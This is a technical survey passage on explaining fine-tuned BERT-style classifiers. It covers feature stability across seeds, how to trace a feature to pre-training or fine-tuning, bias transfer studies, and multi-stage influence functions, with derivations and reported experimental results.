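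A good match between features shows only that both classifiers represent the property. Suppose the two features for praise of the acting have a correlation of 0.95, but removing the feature lowers the margin by 1.8 in one classifier and 0.3 in the other. The feature's influence has then not survived retraining, even though the feature itself has. If one classifier generally produces larger margins, it helps to divide each effect by the standard deviation of that classifier's margins before comparing them.

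The retraining studies above all compared word scores or attention across seeds rather than matching internal features, so they don't show whether features in BERT-style classifiers are more stable. They might be, because if one classifier responds more to "superb" and another to "brilliant", both words may still activate a feature for praise. But dictionaries can divide the same information in different ways, which could make features less stable than word scores.

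Madsen, Ismail and colleagues avoid the matching problem by building their generative model around a fixed library of concepts, which an ordinary BERT classifier doesn't have. Every training run shares this library, so the meaning of the concepts stays comparable across runs, although their weights can still differ.

### What to report

Whether to explain a single classifier or average over several seeds depends on what the explanation is about. Someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier rejected a comment needs an explanation of that classifier. That explanation can be correct even if classifiers trained with other seeds behave differently, and an average over 25 classifiers would mostly describe models that weren't used to make the decision. The explanation should identify the exact checkpoint, and anyone who retrains the classifier should produce a new explanation.

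A claim about the task or the training procedure, such as "classifiers trained on these reviews rely on praise for the acting", needs evidence from classifiers trained with several different seeds. It is natural to report the distribution of a feature's contribution across these classifiers, including its typical value, its range, and the share of classifiers in which it has the same sign. Bogaert and colleagues argue for reporting a distribution even when explaining a single decision. They point out that in a legal setting, presenting one of many equally good explanations would be partly arbitrary. That is a good objection to choosing a classifier arbitrarily, but once a particular classifier has made the decision, the explanation for that classifier is still the relevant one.

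Averages are useful for ranking features across seeds. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties when the order remains unclear. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to rank a pair:

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If the differences are normally distributed, averaging over $M$ models puts the two scores in the wrong order about 5% of the time. For a difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, 11 models are enough. This is practical for most BERT-style classifiers. Bogaert and colleagues needed about 4 minutes per pass over 8,000 articles, so 25 classifiers with two passes each would take a little over three hours.

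An average can also fail to match any of the classifiers. If praise contributes 2 in half the classifiers and nothing in the rest, the average of 1 is wrong for all of them. A report should therefore show the individual values next to the average and, if they form separate clusters, explain each cluster separately. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* also advises treating texts on which accurate models strongly disagree as uncertain cases, instead of giving a single explanation without qualification.

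## Finding out which training stage a feature came from

Repeating fine-tuning with new seeds uses the same checkpoint and task data each time, so it can't show which of them produced a feature. To find out, we have to change one training stage and keep the other the same.

A feature in a fine-tuned classifier can arise in one of three ways. Pre-training may have created it, and fine-tuning only connected it to a class. Fine-tuning may have reshaped an existing feature, for example by narrowing one for praise in general until it responded only to praise for the acting. Or fine-tuning may have created it, in which case no feature of the pre-trained checkpoint responded to the same texts. Even a new feature usually combines older ones, so the difference between reshaping and creating is a matter of degree.

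### Experiments that separate the histories

Comparing the feature's activations in the two checkpoints is a natural start, but it shows only whether the feature was present before fine-tuning. Three retraining experiments provide more evidence. These are the results we would expect for praise for the acting:

| Experiment | Pre-training created it | Fine-tuning reshaped it | Fine-tuning created it |
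|---|---|---|---|
| Train only a new head on the frozen pre-trained encoder | Present, and removing it lowers the margin | Only the older, broader version is present | Absent |
| Train a randomly initialised encoder on the same task data | Probably absent | Probably absent | May be present |
| Fine-tune on reviews in which praise for the acting is equally common in both classes | Present, with little influence | Closer to its older version | Probably absent |

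The random encoder gives the least certain evidence. If the feature appears, the task data are enough to produce it, but pre-training may still have produced it in the actual classifier. If it doesn't appear, the dataset may simply be too small for a network of this size to learn much from it. Changing the task data also needs a control, because balancing the reviews usually means discarding some. Training another classifier after discarding the same number of reviews at random shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

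### When the task data fit two rules

Pre-training can also affect which of its features a classifier uses. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with 13 RoBERTa models. They pre-trained 12 from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

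They then fine-tuned every model on 20 artificial tasks that could each be solved with either of two rules. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither property. A classifier could therefore get every label right with a linguistic rule about the verb or a surface rule about "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. The score is the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the linguistic rule, so 1 means it always followed that rule and −1 means it always followed the surface rule.

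Control tasks, in which only one rule fitted the labels, tested whether the models could learn each property. Most models learned them almost perfectly, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic properties.

On the ambiguous tasks, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and even it often adopted the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The models with 1 billion words of pre-training switched to the linguistic rule when the contradicting sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models with 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those with 1 million never switched completely. Which rule a model adopted also depended on the surface property. Most models ignored sentence length even without the contradicting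 sentences but strongly preferred rules about capital letters.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pre-training and learn to prefer them much later. The evidence for the preference is good, though RoBERTa-base's pre-training also included news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its stronger preference. The evidence for early representation is weaker because fine-tuning on the control tasks updated all the weights, so a model that passed could have learned the feature at that stage. Freezing the encoder would have been a better test.

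### How the checkpoint can settle the choice

Pre-training can determine which of two features a classifier uses when the labels don't distinguish between them. Suppose, for example, that a frozen encoder represents a linguistic property with strength 3 and a surface property with strength 1. In the training data, both are positive in one class and negative in the other. The head is a single matrix whose weights start at zero.

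Each step of gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength, so the weights of the linguistic and surface features stay in the ratio 3 to 1. A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its strength, so the contributions are in the ratio 9 to 1. When the two properties conflict in a new text, the classifier follows the linguistic one. If pre-training had instead given the linguistic property a strength of 1 and the surface property a strength of 2, the contributions would be in the ratio 1 to 4, and the same labels would produce a classifier that follows the surface property.

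Real fine-tuning also changes the encoder, and Warstadt and colleagues didn't test whether this mechanism explains their results. But the mechanism does show why a feature can come from one training stage and be used because of another. The task data may be why the classifier uses *some* feature that predicts the label, while the checkpoint determines which one.

### Does bias in the checkpoint carry over?

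In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed both stages to find out whether social bias in RoBERTa-base leads to bias in classifiers fine-tuned from it. Some classifiers predicted which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and others detected toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages.

For occupations, the measure of the checkpoint's bias was how strongly it associated each job with "she" or "he" in simple sentences. The measure of the classifier's bias was the difference in how often it predicted the right occupation for she/her and he/him biographies. For toxicity, the measures were how negative the checkpoint's predicted words were after terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and how often the classifier flagged harmless comments containing those terms.

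The two biases correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Most of this correlation, which could suggest transfer from the checkpoint, disappeared once Steed and colleagues accounted for the task data. In their regression for occupations, reducing the checkpoint's preference for "she" by 0.3 on a logarithmic scale was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of recognition rates, compared with 6.5% for a 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies. The checkpoint mattered more for toxicity, where a one-standard-deviation increase in negativity was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions.

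The interventions mostly agree with the regression for occupations. Classifiers trained from a randomly initialised encoder had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pre-trained ones (a correlation of 0.93). Removing a bias direction from the checkpoint's embeddings also left the classifier's bias roughly the same, even at 50 times the standard strength. However, balancing the pronouns within each occupation also changed the pattern little (a correlation of 0.94). The share of she/her biographies therefore predicts the bias but isn't its direct cause, which may be how the biographies describe people.

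For toxicity, the results look different when we put two of the interventions together. The table gives the correlation between each version's bias across identity terms and that of the ordinary classifier:

| Encoder | All comments | Without comments that mention the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Randomly initialised | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Pre-training or fine-tuning alone can produce much of the pattern, which disappears only when neither stage can supply it. Because the two stages are partly redundant, changing only one understates that stage's effect. The random encoder's results need some caution because its accuracy on toxicity was only 67.4%, compared with 94.3% with pre-training. Still, the 0.93 in the top row is good evidence that pre-training can supply a harmful association even when the task data never mention the group.

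Steed and colleagues conclude that reducing bias before fine-tuning is mostly futile in the cases they studied. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success from fine-tuning the encoder on a related task with an objective that reduces bias, then replacing the head and fine-tuning again on the final task. Further training can change how the whole encoder uses a word, whereas subtracting one direction from the embeddings may leave related information intact. Both studies measured bias in the predictions, so neither shows which internal features carried it.

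### Deriving the influence of one pre-training text

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended them to models trained in two stages.

Let $W$ be the encoder's weights, $U$ the weights of the word-prediction layer and $\Theta$ those of the classification head. Pre-training minimises $G(W,U)$, the average loss over $m$ texts, where $g(z)$ is the loss on text $z$. Fine-tuning minimises $F(W,\Theta)$ on the task data. We want to explain $f$, the classifier's loss on a test text $x$. If we add a small weight $\varepsilon$ to text $z$, pre-training minimises $G+\varepsilon g(z)$ instead. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/m$ removes the text. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes with $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$.

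With a frozen encoder, the derivation has three steps. Subscripts stand for derivatives.

1. The test loss depends on the head and the encoder, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=f_\Theta^\top\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon}+f_W^\top\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}$$

2. At the end of fine-tuning, the slope of $F$ with respect to the head is zero. If the encoder shifts slightly, the head must shift too, so that the slope stays at zero:

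$$F_{\Theta\Theta}\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon}+F_{\Theta W}\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon}=-F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}$$

3. The same reasoning applies to pre-training. With $H_G$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $G$, and $[\cdot]_W$ for the part of a vector that belongs to the encoder,

$$\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}=-\big[H_G^{-1}\nabla g(z)\big]_W$$

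Substituting the second and third results into the first gives

$$I(z,x)=-\big(f_W-F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}f_\Theta\big)^\top\big[H_G^{-1}\nabla g(z)\big]_W$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would increase the loss on $x$. For BERT, $g(z)$ would include the masked-word loss, which depends on which words are masked, so averaging the gradient over several random masks would make sense.

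Ordinary fine-tuning also updates the encoder, which makes the link to pre-training harder to express. The pre-trained weights, now $\bar W$, are only a starting point, and if $F$ had a single minimum, fine-tuning would reach it from any starting point. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that fine-tuning stays close to where it started, and represent this with a penalty:

$$\min_{W,\Theta}\; F(W,\Theta)+\alpha\|W-\bar W\|^2$$

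The slopes must again stay at zero when $\bar W$ shifts, which gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} d\Theta/d\varepsilon\\ dW/d\varepsilon\end{bmatrix}
=\begin{bmatrix}F_{\Theta\Theta}&F_{\Theta W}\\F_{W\Theta}&F_{WW}+2\alpha I\end{bmatrix}^{-1}
\begin{bmatrix}0\\2\alpha\,d\bar W/d\varepsilon\end{bmatrix}$$

The third step supplies $d\bar W/d\varepsilon$, and the first step turns the result into a score.

In a model with a single encoder weight and a fixed head, the penalty preserves a fraction $2\alpha/(k+2\alpha)$ of any shift in the pre-trained weight, where $k$ is the curvature of $F$. With $\alpha=0.01$, about 2% of the shift remains after fine-tuning when $k$ is 1, and all of it remains when $k$ is 0. In this model, pre-training therefore has the most lasting effect on whatever the task data don't determine.

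### How accurate the scores are

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues removed individual pre-training images, repeated both training stages and measured the change in loss. They used small image classifiers, such as one pre-trained to tell birds from frogs and then fine-tuned on eight other classes. When the encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.62 on one dataset and 0.47 on another. When the encoder was updated, the correlation was 0.40, so the scores accounted for only about 16% of the variation in the measured effects. Tripling the amount of fine-tuning data and the number of training steps reduced the average size of the influence scores from 0.22 to 0.15.

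The only text experiment used a sentiment classifier for political tweets, built on a frozen encoder from ELMo, an older recurrent language model. Chen and colleagues scored the influence of 1,000 pre-training sentences. For a tweet about tax cuts in Florida, the sentence scored as most influential was about Gordon Brown and security control in five provinces. The connection isn't obvious, and Chen and colleagues didn't check the scores by retraining, so there is no way to tell whether the sentence mattered.

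The derivation assumes that both training stages ended at a point where the gradient is zero, that the Hessians are invertible, and that the effect of removing a text can be predicted from a small change in that text's weight in the loss. Three epochs of fine-tuning may not be enough to meet the first assumption. If fine-tuning also updates the encoder, the user must choose $\alpha$, the strength of a penalty that real fine-tuning doesn't use.

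Cost is the other obstacle. ELMo has 93.6 million weights, so storing its full second-derivative matrix would take about 35 million gigabytes. Chen and colleagues avoid this with conjugate gradients, an iterative method whose running time is proportional to

$$(m\,p_1+n\,p_2)\,r$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two models, $n$ is the number of task examples and $r$ is the number of iterations. Scoring a sentence for ELMo took 0.94 seconds on average. At that rate, scoring all 30 million pre-training sentences one after another would take almost 11 months.

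### Newer influence methods

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by approximating the second-derivative matrix separately for each layer. They also score only pre-training texts that resemble the test text, so they could miss influential texts that look different. In a small language model, the approximation took about 4 seconds to score 500 examples after 70 minutes of preparation, while conjugate gradients took 15 minutes. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.61.

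Fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their original length in the two pairs of generative models used to check the closeness assumption. This supports the penalty as an approximation, although a small movement can still change a particular feature considerably. When the scores were used to find sentences that state a given fact, the two-stage method beat a single-stage one at suitable settings, but the results were "far from perfect retrieval".

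None of these experiments used a masked language model. The closest evidence is for SOURCE, a 2024 method that approximates how a change carries over from each stretch of training to the next. It suits models trained in several stages because it doesn't treat all of training as a search for one minimum. According to Bao and colleagues, SOURCE outperformed influence functions on BERT, but they couldn't compare it with their own method because SOURCE's code wasn't available.

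*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for large language models only weakly matched the effects of changing the training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) also warns that a training example may score highly because of a property that merely accompanies the one of interest. For instance, a text might seem to have taught the classifier about praise for the acting when its influence came from its mention of an award.

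### From influential examples to the words in them

Knowing which words in a training example made it influential helps with this problem. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, developed a method for this on BERT classifiers. (In the title, "feature attribution" means word attribution.) An artefact is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has no real connection to the task. The method works like this:

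1. Choose validation texts that are likely to expose artefacts, such as ones the classifier gets wrong.
2. For each text, rank the task examples by their influence on the prediction, using only the last layer's weights to save time. A cheaper version ranks them by how similar their vectors are to the text's.
3. Score the words in the highest- and lowest-ranked examples, for instance by the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word's embedding.
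4. Count which words most often come out on top, then change those words in new texts to see whether the predictions change.

One test used film reviews that contained a rating, such as "8/10". Changing the ratings to contradict the reviews flipped 34% of the predictions, so the classifier clearly relied on them. The table shows how often each method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for a review:

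| Method | Rating found |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the review itself | 78% |
| Influential examples, all words weighted equally | 0% |
| Influential examples with gradients | 98% |
| Similar examples with gradients | 84% |
| Similar examples with a word-count classifier | 99% |

The word-count classifier learns to distinguish the most similar training examples from the least similar ones. Its 99% score is impressive for a method of finding artefacts, but it doesn't show that BERT learned to use ratings from the most similar examples, because an example can be similar without having influenced the model.

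The method can also find patterns that don't depend on a particular word. BERT classifiers for MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. On texts where this caused an error, combining similar examples with gradients selected a word that occurred in both sentences of the training example 71.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. Using influence scores instead of similarity lowered the rate to 37.9%.

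In a classifier for offensive tweets, the method picked out tokens including "white", "you" and exclamation marks. Masking "white" flipped the label of 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and masking an exclamation mark flipped 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. These figures come from an ordinary classifier, so the [MASK] token itself may have caused some of the flips.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find artefacts planted in film reviews. The students found 47.0% of the artefacts with the combined method, 31.6% with word scores for the test review, and 3.7% with influential examples alone. The study is small, but the 3.7% result suggests that showing people only influential examples is of little use.

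The method depends on a validation set that contains the artefact, and it traces predictions only to task data. It can show that the classifier learned during fine-tuning to treat "8/10" as a sign of a positive review, but not whether the encoder had already learned during pre-training that 8 out of 10 is a good rating.

### Tracing a single feature

Researchers have traced individual internal features to training data, but in generative models. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test loss in the influence function with a feature's activation $a_v$, where the feature can be a probe's direction or come from a sparse autoencoder. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L$ for the training loss and $H$ for its second-derivative matrix, the influence of a fine-tuning example $z$ on the feature is

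$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta a_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

They applied this to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless and harmful data such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples with the most influence on a direction for "evil" and retraining made the models' answers less malicious, and worked better than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. However, a language model judged the answers, so the experiment tested behaviour and not the feature itself.

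Scoring each example by projecting its own activation onto the feature's direction often worked nearly as well and was about 20 times as fast. But this score is poor evidence of where a feature came from, because a text can activate a feature that the checkpoint already had.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) calculate the influence of pre-training samples on a model component using only that component's weights. They studied attention heads in small Pythia models, including heads that continue repeated patterns. Removing at most 10% of the training samples, chosen by influence, delayed or weakened these heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. But the models eventually reached similar levels either way, so the chosen samples affected when the heads developed more than whether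 they did. For sparse-autoencoder features, they give only preliminary examples.

Neither study used a masked language model or followed a feature through both training stages. The two-stage derivation suggests how to do so. With a single-matrix head, a feature contributes $a_ju_j$ to the margin, where $u_j=w\cdot d_j$ is its effect per unit of activation. If we keep the direction $d_j$ fixed, the influence of a training example on the contribution splits into two parts:

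$$\frac{d(a_ju_j)}{d\varepsilon}=u_j\frac{da_j}{d\varepsilon}+a_j\frac{du_j}{d\varepsilon}$$

The first part is the example's effect on how strongly the encoder represents the feature, and the second is its effect on how the head uses the feature. If the encoder is frozen, the first part is zero for every task example. If fine-tuning updates the encoder, a task example whose effect is mainly in the first part is evidence that fine-tuning reshaped or created the feature.

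For task examples, researchers could check these estimates with a reasonable amount of compute by removing the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuning again with several seeds, and measuring the feature's activation and its effect per unit of activation separately. As a control, they could remove the same number of random examples that also activate the feature. Comparing the results would show whether the model learned the feature from the highest-ranked examples or whether those examples only contain it.
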